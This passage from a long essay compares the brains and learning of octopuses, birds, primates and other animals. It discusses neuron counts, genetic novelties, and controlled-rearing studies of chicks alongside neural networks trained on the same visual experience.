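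The vertical lobe also resembles the hippocampus in finer detail. In both, some fibres have large endings that contact the main cells of the next stage and small endings that contact mostly inhibitory cells. At the large endings in the hippocampus, LTP works without NMDA receptors, as it does in the octopus.

The number of times this plan evolved is uncertain. The cerebellum and hippocampus both belong to vertebrates, so they show only that one lineage can use it in two places. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* found molecular similarities between cells in the vertical lobe and the Kenyon cells of flies. These similarities may come from a common ancestor with a simple learning centre, as some biologists in the deep homology dispute believe, or cells that do similar work may have independently come to use similar genes. Either way, most of the lobe's structure probably evolved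 in the cephalopod line, since clams and most snails have nothing like it.

The design seems to need few genetic instructions, because a growing brain can repeat a few cell types and one wiring rule millions of times. Small versions can also be useful. A fly can learn about smells with only 2,000 Kenyon cells, so evolution could enlarge the layer in steps. But the octopus's middle layer doesn't mix inputs, and that mixing explains much of the design's power in other animals. The octopus's design therefore has less in common with theirs than a description of signals spreading out and converging suggests.

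### Random wiring and what the genome can still fix

Byrnes argues that circuits of this kind have to learn from scratch. If chance determines which inputs each small cell combines, the genome cannot encode in advance what any particular cell will respond to. Evolved starting connections in the next stage would not solve this, because settings that suited one animal's random wiring would be useless in another's.

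Whether this holds for octopuses depends on how random their wiring is. Bidel and colleagues suspect that the simple cells connected to each input fibre are scattered at random through the lobe. If so, an output cell probably wouldn't start with connections tuned to the outline of a crab. But the genome could still determine where the cell's signals go, what they do (such as stopping an attack), and which events count as punishment. One group of fibres contacts almost only the complex cells, and Young speculated that similar fibres carry pain signals. Bidel and colleagues suggest that a sudden burst of signals from these fibres could suppress an attack without learning. The lobe may therefore combine a fairly general learning method with quite specific priors about what the learning is for.

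### New genes and edited messages

Octopuses and their relatives have some very unusual genetic features, many of them active in the nervous system. These could be the result of a long evolutionary search specific to their lineage, even though the circuit looks easy to evolve.

MicroRNAs are short pieces of RNA that attach to the messages copied from genes and usually reduce how much protein the cell makes from them. *MicroRNAs are deeply linked to the emergence of the complex octopus brain* (Zolotarov, Fromm and colleagues, 2022) reports 138 microRNA families in two octopus species. Ninety of these appeared after the octopus and oyster lines separated, while the oysters gained five. Zebrafish, frogs and chickens have between 100 and 107 families each.

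Of the 90 new families, 12 also occur in the nautilus, which has a simpler brain. Another 43 occur in octopuses and squid but not the nautilus, and 34 of those are most active in nervous tissue. The places where the new microRNAs attach have changed unusually little in the 50 million years or so since the two octopus species separated. This suggests that they are useful, because natural selection tends to preserve useful sequences.

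Some gene families have also expanded, including the one for protocadherins, cell-surface proteins that help vertebrate neurons recognise one another. *Genome and transcriptome mechanisms driving cephalopod evolution* (2022) counts 168 protocadherin genes in one octopus and 288 in one squid, more than in other animals with a left and a right side. *In silico Identification and Expression of Protocadherin Gene Family in Octopus vulgaris* (2019) reports that many of these copies arose separately in the octopus and squid lineages.

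Another expanded family is the C2H2 zinc fingers, proteins that attach to DNA and help switch genes on and off. In *Characterization of C2H2 superfamily expansions in cephalopods*, Holzinger, Ritschard and colleagues (2025) traced the expansion to an early wave of gene copying in the shared ancestors of octopuses and squid, then separate waves in each line. They found 1,453 of these proteins in the California two-spot octopus but only 228 in the common octopus, the species used in most of the learning experiments. Either the counts depend heavily on the quality of the genetic data, or an octopus can learn well with far fewer of these proteins.

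RNA editing is the most unusual of these features. Enzymes change single letters in the RNA copy of a gene, so the cell builds a slightly different protein from the one its DNA specifies. The 2025 review *Unraveling ADAR-Mediated Protein Recoding* gives between 54,000 and 86,000 such sites across four species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. *Squid express conserved ADAR orthologs that possess novel features* (2023) cites a search that found only about 1,000 in humans.

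It is unclear how much of this editing is useful. *The preponderance of nonsynonymous A-to-I RNA editing in coleoids is nonadaptive* (2019) argues that most of it brings no advantage. Even an edit that natural selection preserves might only repair the effect of a harmful mutation, leaving the animal no better off than if the mutation had never happened. Shoshan, Liscovitch-Brauer and colleagues (2021) reply in *Adaptive Proteome Diversification by Nonsynonymous A-to-I RNA Editing in Coleoid Cephalopods* that the repair explanation does not fit how editing sites have changed over time. They think many of the editing sites shared by several species are beneficial.

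The best evidence that RNA editing is beneficial concerns temperature. Octopuses in cold water edit the RNA for a certain potassium channel more often than those in warm water, and the edit makes the channel close faster. *The evolution and adaptation of A-to-I RNA editing* described this in 2017 as the only verified case of adaptation by RNA editing. The edit helps neurons work in the cold, which any active animal needs whether or not it learns much.

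### What the genetic evidence is worth

None of these studies disabled a new microRNA, removed extra gene copies or blocked an edit and then tested whether an octopus learned less well. Their evidence for a link with learning is where the genes are active and which animals have them. *miRNA regulation in brain tissue space*, a 2026 review, describes the link between microRNAs and complex nervous systems as a correlation.

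A gene's activity in nervous tissue is also poor evidence that it is involved in learning in these animals. Octopuses and squid evolved arms with suckers and skin that changes colour, and these features need many neurons to control them. The nautilus lacks suckers and colour-changing skin as well as a large brain, so comparing it with octopuses cannot show which of these changes the new genes served. Some of the genes may have helped to build a larger nervous system, whatever it was used for.

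The number of new genes does not measure how long the evolutionary search took either. A microRNA is about 22 letters long, so 90 of them contain only about 4,000 bits of information. Their binding sites also had to evolve, but such short sequences often appear by chance. The genetic evidence shows that the octopus line kept changing long after it separated from other molluscs, but it cannot show that octopuses needed these changes to become good learners.

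### How the lobe compares with a pallium

The known functions of the vertical lobe are narrower than those of a pallium. It helps octopuses remember which objects to avoid, and its output cells seem mainly to restrain attacks. A pallium also plans movements, represents abstract rules and can hold information in mind. Holding information in mind requires sustained activity, and Bidel and colleagues found almost no loops in the vertical lobe that could sustain it. Signals may still loop through other parts of the brain, because the lobe sends its output to a region below it that sends fibres back.

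The vertical lobe is therefore more like a hippocampus or a cerebellum than a whole pallium. An octopus's broader abilities, whatever their extent, must depend on how the lobe works with the optic lobes, the frontal lobes and the arms. Much less is known about how those regions learn. This weakens the argument that octopuses reached general learning with one simple circuit. Flies have a similar circuit, which mixes inputs more in its middle layer than the octopus's does, but they do not solve problems as octopuses appear to. Size may explain part of the difference, but so may the quality of the information the circuit receives and the range of actions it can influence.

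Researchers could use the problem of the balls and cubes to test how much the octopus's version can do. They could train octopuses to avoid red balls and white cubes but attack red cubes and white balls, then compare intact animals with those whose input fibres had been cut. If only the intact animals learned, the lobe would probably be contributing more than a simple sum of features. Researchers would also need to record from the input fibres to check whether an earlier region had already combined colour and shape. The 2025 *NSF Workshop Report* notes that researchers can now record brain activity in freely moving octopuses, which was difficult because the animals have no bones to hold equipment in place and tend to pull it off.

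## Whether neuron number explains ability better than brain design

An octopus and a fruit fly have learning circuits with a broadly similar plan, but the octopus has about 5,000 times as many neurons, which may be why it can solve more problems. If ability rises with the number of neurons whatever the brain's design, then the particular design matters less, and so does any long evolutionary search that produced it. A lineage would need only a workable design and enough energy to run a larger version of it. But if animals with equal numbers of neurons differ widely in ability, or animals with very different numbers perform alike, something other than number must be responsible.

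### Counting neurons

Most recent neuron counts come from a method called the isotropic fractionator. Researchers grind a piece of brain in detergent until the cells break open and only their nuclei remain whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei gives the number of cells. The researchers add a dye that makes the nuclei glow and count them in a few tiny samples of the liquid. They then add an antibody that attaches to a protein in the nuclei of neurons, to measure what share of the cells were neurons.

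Suppose 10-microlitre samples contain 400 nuclei on average, and the liquid totals 20 millilitres. That is 2,000 such samples, so the tissue had 800,000 cells. If 300 of the 500 nuclei checked belong to neurons, the tissue had 480,000 neurons.

Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues used this method on 28 bird species, from the zebra finch to the emu, in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016). Parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. More than half of these birds' neurons are in the pallium, compared with about 19% in primates. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016) reports that a macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque monkey, although the macaw's brain is about the size of a walnut and the macaque's is about the size of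 a lemon.

Güntürkün, Ströckens and colleagues (2017) report in *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* that a raven's pallium has 1.2 billion neurons. They report that this is 17 times as many as a pigeon has, and that a macaw has 27 times as many as a pigeon, which implies about 1.9 billion for the macaw.

These figures are uncertain, so small differences between species mean little. The macaw count came from a single bird. Even for humans, three studies cited in *The uniqueness of the human brain* found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, and individuals within each study differed by a factor of about two.

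### How neuron size changes with brain size

In most mammals, neurons get larger as brains do, so doubling a brain's mass less than doubles the number of neurons. In primates, parrots and songbirds, doubling the mass roughly doubles the number. If neuron number rises in direct proportion to mass, a brain ten times as heavy has ten times as many neurons. If it rises as mass to the power 0.6, an exponent chosen for illustration, the heavier brain has only about four times as many.

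Neuroanatomists used to think that larger brains needed larger neurons to connect over longer distances. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who worked on the 2016 bird study, told Vanderbilt University that most neurons in bird brains stay small and connect locally, and only a few grow long. Her co-author Tecumseh Fitch gives another reason birds can fit so many neurons into small brains in the University of Vienna's *Birds Pack More Neurons into Smaller Brains* (2016). The mammalian neocortex has a fixed number of layers, so it can add neurons only by spreading sideways, which requires longer and thicker connections. In humans, these connections take up almost half the space. Bird neurons are grouped in clusters, so they can be added wherever they are useful. This contrast is probably too simple, since the sensory areas of the bird pallium also have layers and columns.

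Neuron number and brain design are not really rival explanations. A bird's brain design is part of the reason it can fit so many neurons into a small head, so evolution may have had to find that design to reach that number.

### When the numbers rose

Kverková and colleagues compared neuron counts for 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals. Birds and mammals have about 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same body size. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has about 83 million neurons, half as many as a goldcrest, a 4.5-gram songbird. Most of the extra neurons in birds and mammals are in the cerebellum rather than the pallium.

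The four major rises happened in the ancestors of mammals, of birds, of monkeys and apes, and of the core land birds, which include parrots, songbirds, falcons, hawks and owls. Crows and parrots therefore probably inherited much of their dense packing of neurons from the same ancestor. Hawks and owls inherited it too, but they aren't known for solving unfamiliar problems.

Kverková and colleagues think that warm blood made the early increases in neuron number sustainable. Neurons use energy even at rest, which is a serious problem for reptiles because they survive by saving energy. An animal that already burns a lot of food to keep warm can add neurons with a much smaller percentage increase in its energy use. The naked mole-rat, a mammal that regulates its temperature poorly, has a forebrain neuron density about as low as a reptile's. If this explanation is right, reptiles may have lacked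 the energy for large numbers of neurons rather than a brain design that could use them. But warm blood can't be a general requirement for having many neurons, because the cold-blooded octopus has about six times as many as the Asian water monitor, which has the highest count of any lizard or snake in the study.

### What a neuron costs

Herculano-Houzel (2011) found in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates. The number of neurons therefore largely determines how much energy a mammal's brain needs. AI Impacts expected the same to hold for birds.

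It does not hold for pigeons. In *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022) gave pigeons radioactive glucose and used a scanner to measure how quickly their brains absorbed it. Awake birds used about 27 micromoles per 100 grams of brain per minute. At roughly 150 million neurons per gram, each neuron used about a third as much glucose as an average mammalian neuron. Onur Güntürkün, who worked on the study, said in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022) that he had expected some saving because bird neurons are smaller, but the saving was larger than he expected. Birds' warmer bodies and other, unidentified factors may also contribute.

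The result helps to explain how birds can sustain so many neurons, though the researchers did not scan crows or parrots. But a bird neuron may also do less work than a mammal neuron. Neurons spend much of their energy on signalling, so one that uses less energy may signal less. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds lack pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the mammalian cortex, and so need more neurons for the same computation. However, AI Impacts cites work reporting that these cells are common in the bird pallium. Until this is settled, we cannot assume that a bird and a mammal with the same number of neurons have the same computing power.

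### Innovation in birds and breeding in guppies

The best evidence that neuron number matters comes from comparisons within one group of animals. Güntürkün and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of 111 bird species in which the number of neurons in the pallium was the best predictor of complex cognition. The analysis measured cognition by innovation in the wild, using more than 4,400 published reports of birds eating new foods or finding food in new ways. It allowed for how closely the species were related and how much ornithologists had studied them. The number of neurons in the brainstem predicted innovation less well. Innovation was lower in species with more densely packed neurons, whose brains tend to be smaller.

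Birds with more neurons in the pallium also tend to take longer to develop after hatching, so some of the apparent benefit of extra neurons could come from having more time to learn. Innovation also depends on opportunity, because a bird that eats one abundant food has little reason to try another.

Breeding experiments avoid some of these problems. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, counted neurons in guppies from lines bred for larger or smaller brains. Relative brain mass differed by more than 15% between the lines, and the larger brains had correspondingly more neurons. Earlier tests had also found cognitive differences between the lines. Evolution can evidently add neurons quickly once a species has a brain that can use them, but the experiment does not show how hard it was for such a brain to evolve.

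### A comparison of two parrots and two monkeys

To compare bird and primate brain designs, AI Impacts chose a bird and a monkey with about three billion neurons in the whole brain, the blue-and-yellow macaw (3.1 billion) and the squirrel monkey (3.2 billion). It also chose a bird and a monkey with about half as many, the grey parrot (1.6 billion) and the owl monkey (1.5 billion). If neuron number matters more than design, the macaw's abilities should be closer to the squirrel monkey's than to the grey parrot's.

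Hardly any tests have been given to all four animals, so the researcher, Tegan McCaslin, collected reports of how they and their close relatives behave in the wild. She summarised the behaviour by category and, where she could, removed clues to whether the animal was a bird or a primate. She then asked people recruited online to rate how cognitively complex the behaviour seemed. The final analysis used answers from 77 people.

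| Difference in average rating | Squirrel monkey minus owl monkey | Macaw minus grey parrot | Squirrel monkey minus macaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 3.7* | 3.6* | 0.1 |
| Navigation and shelter | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0* |
| Social life | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Care of young | not measured | −0.4 | 0.1 |

*Statistically significant

The participants considered tool use the most important category, so the animals with more neurons did better overall. Neither birds nor primates were clearly better. AI Impacts concludes that the results are weak evidence that birds and primates with similar numbers of neurons have similar abilities.

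Even that may be too strong, because the advantage of the larger brains depends entirely on tool use. In the other categories, neither of the animals with more neurons scored significantly higher than its relative with fewer. The tool-use scores are also doubtful. McCaslin found no reports of wild grey parrots or owl monkeys using tools and treated this as evidence that they do not, although captive grey parrots do. Grey parrots and owl monkeys are also warier of new objects than the other two animals, and much of the information on grey parrots came from a single author. No one has checked whether such ratings agree with animals' performance in experiments.

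The macaw and the squirrel monkey also had matching neuron counts in the whole brain, not in the pallium. About three-fifths of the macaw's neurons are in its pallium, a much larger share than is typical of primates. If those are the neurons that matter, the macaw should probably have outperformed the squirrel monkey rather than tied with it.

### Ravens, pigeons and chimpanzees

A chimpanzee has about 7.4 billion neurons in its cortex, six times as many as a raven has in its pallium, yet ravens have matched chimpanzees on many tests. Pigeons' abilities are even harder to explain by neuron number, since they have only about 70 million pallial neurons. In a 2017 review, Güntürkün and colleagues compared performance in five areas where researchers had tested pigeons or doves, crows and their relatives, and primates in similar ways. Pigeons did as well as primates in three.

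In one experiment, monkeys learned to put pictures of one to four items in order of number, and could then order larger numbers they had not practised. Pigeons needed many more trials to learn the task but did equally well with the new numbers. Pigeons also matched monkeys at short-term memory and at telling new four-letter English words from nonsense. They did poorly at recognising themselves in mirrors, and their close relatives, ring doves, could not track an object through several hidden moves.

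The review concludes that neuron number predicts poorly what an animal can eventually do, but predicts better how fast it learns and how easily it applies a rule to something new. This matters because general learning is mainly about speed and transfer. A task that pigeons can eventually master may also be too easy to show what a chimpanzee gains from its extra neurons.

Perhaps only some neurons matter for ability. Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022), in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, predicted that crows would have unusually many neurons in the associative areas of the pallium. They compared three crow species with pigeons, chickens and ostriches, using four birds of each. The crows had a twofold lead in associative neurons. This did not simply reflect a larger total, because only rooks had significantly more neurons than ostriches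 in the pallium as a whole.

This also narrows the gap with apes. In *Why birds are smart*, Güntürkün and colleagues report that crows have roughly as many associative neurons as chimpanzees have neurons in the prefrontal cortex. They admit that the comparison is not entirely fair, since chimpanzees also have associative neurons outside the prefrontal cortex. If the location of neurons matters this much, brain design is part of the explanation along with neuron number, because design determines how a brain divides its neurons among regions.

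### Elephants, whales and animals without a pallium

Elephants are a problem for the idea that total neuron number explains ability. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a human's, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion, fewer than a chimpanzee's, and *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* describes elephants as less able than chimpanzees at using tools.

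| Animal | Neurons in the pallium or cortex |
|---|---|
| Pigeon | about 70 million |
| Raven | 1.2 billion |
| Kea | 1.3 billion |
| Macaw | about 1.9 billion |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 7.4 billion |
| Human | about 16 billion |
| Pilot whale | about 37 billion |

Scott Alexander argues in *Neurons And Intelligence* that lists of animals ranked by neuron number match most people's impressions of which animals are clever, and that the difference between the neocortex and the bird pallium does not seem to matter much. He names pilot whales as the main exception. Their neuron count could be wrong, or they could be more intelligent than anyone has been able to show. Alexander also quotes a review by Dicke and Roth, who think that intelligence depends on the number of neurons, how closely they are packed, and how fast signals travel between them. Whales and elephants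 have loosely packed neurons and slow fibres. This may well explain the exception, but spacing and signal speed are features of brain design.

It is hard to decide which of an octopus's neurons to count. The whole nervous system has about 20 times as many as the vertical lobe, but most of them are in the arms, and researchers don't know how much the arm neurons contribute to solving problems. An octopus has far more neurons than the 84 million in a hamster's brain if the whole nervous system is counted, but far fewer if only the vertical lobe is.

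Insects show that some kinds of learning need very few neurons. A bee has about a million, while a pigeon has roughly 70 times as many in its pallium alone. Yet honeybees can learn to choose whichever pattern matches a sample and then apply this abstract rule to new patterns. Pigeons succeeded at this task only after researchers adjusted the procedure. More neurons may still allow an animal to learn a wider range of things or remember more of them.

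### Why related species cannot settle it

Suppose an animal's ability equals its number of neurons multiplied by how much each one contributes, which depends on the brain's design. Each billion neurons adds six points of ability in one group of species and one point in another, so species with one, two and three billion neurons score 6, 12 and 18 in the first group and 1, 2 and 3 in the second. Neuron number predicts ability perfectly within each group, so a biologist who studied only one group could not detect the sixfold difference that design makes between them.

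The 111 bird species all inherited the same basic pallium, reward signals and rules for changing connections, so comparing them cannot show what extra neurons would do without those priors. In some circuits, such as the one that counts a male mouse's victories, extra neurons would do very little.

Comparing birds with primates helps separate the effects of neuron number and brain design, but both groups inherited much from a common ancestor. AI Impacts acknowledges that the brain structures they share might do something essential, but considers this less likely because octopuses are intelligent without them. That argument depends on how general octopus learning is, which is still uncertain.

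Reptiles could provide a better test, because they also descend from the common ancestor of birds and mammals but never had the large increase in neurons. In the data of Kverková and colleagues, an Asian water monitor has 78 million neurons in its brain, a king quail 80 million and a golden hamster 84 million. Researchers could give all three the same series of new problems, keeping the lizard at its preferred body temperature and choosing rewards that each animal works hard for. If the monitor learned as quickly as the other two and was as good at transferring rules, the priors that make extra neurons useful would probably be older than the split between birds and mammals. If it did much worse, birds and mammals would seem to have gained something besides more neurons, although differences in how the three animals divide their neurons between the cerebellum and the rest of the brain could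 also explain the result.

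## How much each animal knows before it learns

Controlled rearing gives more direct evidence of animals' priors than the comparison of lizards with quail, which could not show which priors the animals share. Researchers raise an animal with only the experience they choose to give it, then test what it can do. If it succeeds at something it had no chance to learn, evolution must have produced the ability, or at least made it very quick to learn.

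Most of these experiments use chickens. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* explains that monkeys, rats and pigeons need a caregiver from birth or hatching, and that seeing the caregiver could affect the results. A chick walks on its first day and can grow up alone. Rodents' visual cortex also does not mature normally in the dark, according to *Origins of Knowledge*, so a rat raised in darkness might fail a test because the darkness damaged an ability it would otherwise have had.

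### What newly hatched chicks prefer

Adults immediately recognise a walking person in a film that shows only a few points of light attached to the person's joints, although no single frame looks like a person. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, showed similar animations to chicks that had hatched in the dark and had never seen anything else. The chicks preferred to approach dots that moved like a walking hen rather than the alternatives, which *Life is in motion (through a chick’s eye)* describes as a single frame of the hen that slid along the screen as a rigid block, and dots that moved in arbitrary directions. But the chicks were also drawn to dots that moved like a walking cat.

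Chicks' preference for faces is just as broad. They approach a stuffed hen because of the arrangement of its head and neck, and Lorenzi and Vallortigara (2021) report that chicks do not prefer the hen to a duck or even a polecat. Chicks also approach simple face-like drawings and pictures of human faces.

Such rough descriptions are probably good enough. The nearest moving animal with a head is nearly always the chick's mother, and the chick learns the details of her appearance by imprinting, the rapid learning that attaches it to an object it sees early in life.

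In 2009, Rosa Rugani, Vallortigara and their colleagues also studied how chicks handle number, using chicks raised with five identical objects. At three or four days old, the chicks watched three of the objects disappear behind one screen and two behind another, and tended to go to the screen that hid three. They still chose the larger group after some of the objects had visibly moved, one at a time, from one screen to the other. Nobody had trained the chicks to count, so the experiment shows that they can keep track of small numbers after little experience. But because they had lived with the objects for days, it doesn't show that they can do so without any experience.

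### Babies, monkeys and tortoises

Human newborns also prefer three blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth to other arrangements. In most studies, though, they have already had several hours of visual experience (Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues, 2011, *The Evolution of Social Orienting*), so chicks that have never seen a face are a useful comparison. According to *Face processing in animal models*, Japanese macaques that spent their first months without seeing a face still preferred faces, both human and monkey. After seeing only human or only monkey faces, they came to prefer the kind they had seen.

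Babies, chicks and monkeys are all cared for by parents, so each lineage could have evolved the preference for face-like patterns separately to help find a parent. But Versace, Damini and Stancher (2020) found the same preference in tortoise hatchlings, which live alone and get no parental care, in *Early preference for face-like stimuli in solitary species*. The simplest explanation is that the common ancestor of mammals, birds and reptiles already had it more than 300 million years ago. However, nearly all vertebrates have two eyes above a mouth, and a detector for three dark blobs needs very little genetic information, so several lineages could have evolved one independently.

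The evidence for a shared preference for animal motion is weaker. Two-day-old babies look longer at a hen made of moving dots than at rigid motion, but *Three Months-Old’ Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline* reports that they show no preference between a normal walker and a scrambled one. *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions of a Single Point-of-Light* reports that babies looked longer at the unnatural motion. Looking time is harder to interpret than a chick's walk towards one of two displays, because a baby may look at something that is either attractive or surprising.

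Newborns stick out their tongues when an adult does, but Byrnes notes that they also do it in response to flashing lights and bursts of music, so the response may have nothing to do with imitation. Two respected books treat it as a fact that newborns are imitating the adult, which is a reason to be cautious about claims of what newborns can do.

### Recognising an object from a new side

A preference for faces is a fairly specific prior. Recognising objects is useful for almost everything an animal does, but it is difficult because the same object can look very different from different sides.

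*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Justin Wood tested whether 35 chicks could recognize an object from new viewpoints. Each chick hatched in the dark, then spent a week alone in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one on a screen. The object turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. In the second week, the chamber showed this object on one wall and an unfamiliar one on the opposite wall. The test used 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new to the chick, and automatically recorded which object the chick spent more time with.

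The chicks recognised their object from the new views, even when the new view differed more from the familiar one, pixel by pixel, than the unfamiliar object did. They could not have done this by matching pictures. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* reports that, in related experiments, chicks raised with a single object could also tell objects from their background and remember an object that had moved out of sight.

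This learning works only under certain conditions. Pandey and colleagues report that chicks form a distorted memory of an object if it moves too fast, and fail to recognise it from new viewpoints if it moves jerkily. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks recognised objects with visible surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects, even after seeing the drawings turn through a full circle. Real objects usually move smoothly and always have surfaces, so chicks learn best from the kind of experience their ancestors had.

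### What artificial networks learned in the same chambers

Chicks might hatch with some knowledge of how solid objects look from different sides. To test whether they need it, Pandey and colleagues built virtual copies of Wood's chambers in a video game engine. They recorded 10,000 images in each chamber as an artificial agent moved around, then trained neural networks on these images without labels.

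Most of the networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across an image. This design builds in the assumption that nearby parts of an image belong together. The researchers then froze each network and trained a simple classifier to use its output to tell the two objects apart, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

| Convolutional network | Score before training | Score after training |
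|---|---|---|
| 34 layers | 76.1% | about 80% |
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 4 layers | 52.5% | 77.2% |

The 34-layer network did well with no experience, so its design alone solved much of the problem. The 4-layer network started close to chance, and nearly all its ability came from learning. It used a different training method from the other two networks, so the final scores are not strictly comparable, but they show that built-in structure and learning can partly substitute for each other.

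Pandey and colleagues also trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, which make far fewer assumptions about images than convolutional networks do. The transformers learned only from timing, by treating images that appeared within about 0.3 seconds of one another as views of the same thing and images further apart as different. They matched or exceeded the chicks' scores but did somewhat worse than the convolutional networks. Nearly all the networks that learned from timing also did well and badly on the same viewpoints as the chicks.

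The networks needed no more visual experience than a chick. Pandey and colleagues estimate that their largest image set, 80,000 images, corresponds to about four hours of a newborn animal's life, while the chicks had a week of experience.

The scores still overstate how well the networks did relative to the chicks, because the classifier received labelled examples of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, while the chicks had no labels and had seen only one object from one range. When the classifier also had to learn from a single range, it did worse, though still better than chance. In a stricter test without labels, the researchers measured how accurately the networks reconstructed pictures of the two objects, expecting fewer errors for the familiar one. The convolutional network and three of the four transformers passed, but the largest transformer did not.

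The networks also had nothing to make them approach either object. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) comes closer to the chicks' situation by using artificial agents that controlled their own movements in the virtual chambers. The agents learned to stay near their object, much as imprinted chicks do, but tended to recognise it only from familiar views. Generic learning can therefore account for much of what a chick learns about an object's appearance, but no artificial system in these studies matched all of the chicks' behaviour.

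The results weaken the case for detailed innate knowledge of objects. A chick may need little more than a tendency to group things it sees in quick succession, which would help in almost any environment. But the researchers chose this learning rule for the networks, whereas whatever rule chicks use had to evolve.

### Learning inside the egg

Animals can also learn before they hatch, so an ability present at hatching need not be fully specified by genes. While the visual system is developing, waves of spontaneous activity pass across the retina. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained transformers on up to 160,000 simulated images of these waves, with settings based on recordings from chicks. The trained transformers, unlike untrained ones, were organised much like newborn visual systems. Their early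 layers responded to edges at particular angles, later layers grouped new objects by shape rather than colour, and successive layers responded to larger parts of the image.

This proves only that a generic learner could get its structure this way, not that real brains do. The waves are themselves a prior. If the simulation is right, evolution gives the embryo something to learn from instead of specifying every connection.

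Ducklings hatch with a preference for the calls of their own species, but *Origins of Knowledge* reports that they develop this preference by hearing their own calls while still in the egg.

Cuttlefish also learn in the egg, and they may have a greater need to, because no parent looks after them once they hatch. *Maternal and Embryonic Stress Influence Offspring Behavior in the Cuttlefish Sepia officinalis* reports that embryos get used to repeated light, smells and touch. Newly hatched cuttlefish normally prefer shrimp to crabs, but *Visual Ecology and the Development of Visually Guided Behavior in the Cuttlefish* describes experiments in which embryos that had seen crabs during their last week in the egg later preferred crabs.

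Cuttlefish normally prefer black crabs to white ones, but those that had seen white crabs as embryos preferred white. They also chose black crabs over shrimp, which cuttlefish innately prefer. They had evidently learned something about the shape of a crab and applied it to crabs of another colour. The innate preference for shrimp is specific, but it seems that a few days of experience can change it.

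Cuttlefish get better at hunting with age. *Cephalopods as Predators* reports that the young become able to keep prey in front of them during a chase as the connections between the vertical lobe and the region below it mature. Hatchlings still carry some yolk, which feeds them while they begin to hunt.

Animals that lay many eggs may also have less need for each hatchling to be well prepared. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* notes that octopuses lay from about a hundred to tens of thousands of eggs, and that very few of the young need to survive. In a stable population, a female that lays 10,000 eggs leaves on average two offspring that breed, and many of the others may die because they made the wrong choices early on. The success of a species is therefore weak evidence that each hatchling starts with good priors. Most of this research is on cuttlefish, whose large eggs make them easier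 to study, so much less is known about what octopuses can do when they hatch.

### Long childhoods

Crows, parrots and apes raise a few young for a long time. *Development of cognition in corvids*, a 2026 review, lists extended parental care and a long period before maturity among the features the crow family shares with primates. Parents feed a young animal while it is bad at feeding itself, so it has time to learn skills that take months to become useful.

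Wild New Caledonian crows go on feeding their young for many months after the young leave the nest (Kenward, Rutz and colleagues, 2006, *Development of tool use in New Caledonian crows*). Some populations cut tapered tools from the barbed leaves of pandanus trees. According to *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, juveniles watch their parents closely and take a year or more to make these tools as well as adults do. Parents also leave used tools in holes, where the young can pick them up and try them.

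Animals that receive long parental care can still develop quickly. Pika and colleagues contrast the rapid mental development of ravens with the slower pace of parrots. European jays, magpies and ravens understand much about hidden objects in their first year, around the time they begin to feed themselves and store food.

Cuttlefish show that learning does not require parents. Parental care probably matters most for skills that take long practice to become useful, which may explain why tool-making is common in apes and some crows but not in cephalopods. Causation could also run the other way, since an animal that has to learn more may need its parents for longer. Comparing a few clever lineages cannot separate the two explanations.

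### How a crow came to bend a hook

In 2002, a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty had to get a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube. After her mate flew off with the hooked tool, she bent a straight piece of garden wire into a hook and lifted the bucket out. This became a textbook example of animal innovation, and many people took it as evidence of insight, which means working out a solution mentally rather than by trial and error.

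Experiments with young crows soon showed that the species has a strong prior for using tools. Kenward and colleagues raised four chicks by hand, one of them Betty's daughter. Two regularly watched their human foster parent use a twig to get meat out of holes, and two never saw anyone use a tool. All four began getting food with twigs at similar ages. Before succeeding, they made stereotyped movements that resembled parts of the adult technique. If food rewards had taught them these movements, the movements should have become common only after the rewards began.

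Seeing demonstrations still made a difference. The two birds that had seen them handled twigs more and inserted them into things more often than the birds that had not, and they preferred objects they had seen their foster parent handle.

Hawaiian crows seem to have a similar prior. Rutz and colleagues, in *Tool use in Hawaiian crows*, raised seven without letting them see adults skilled with tools. All seven eventually tried to reach hidden food with sticks or other objects.

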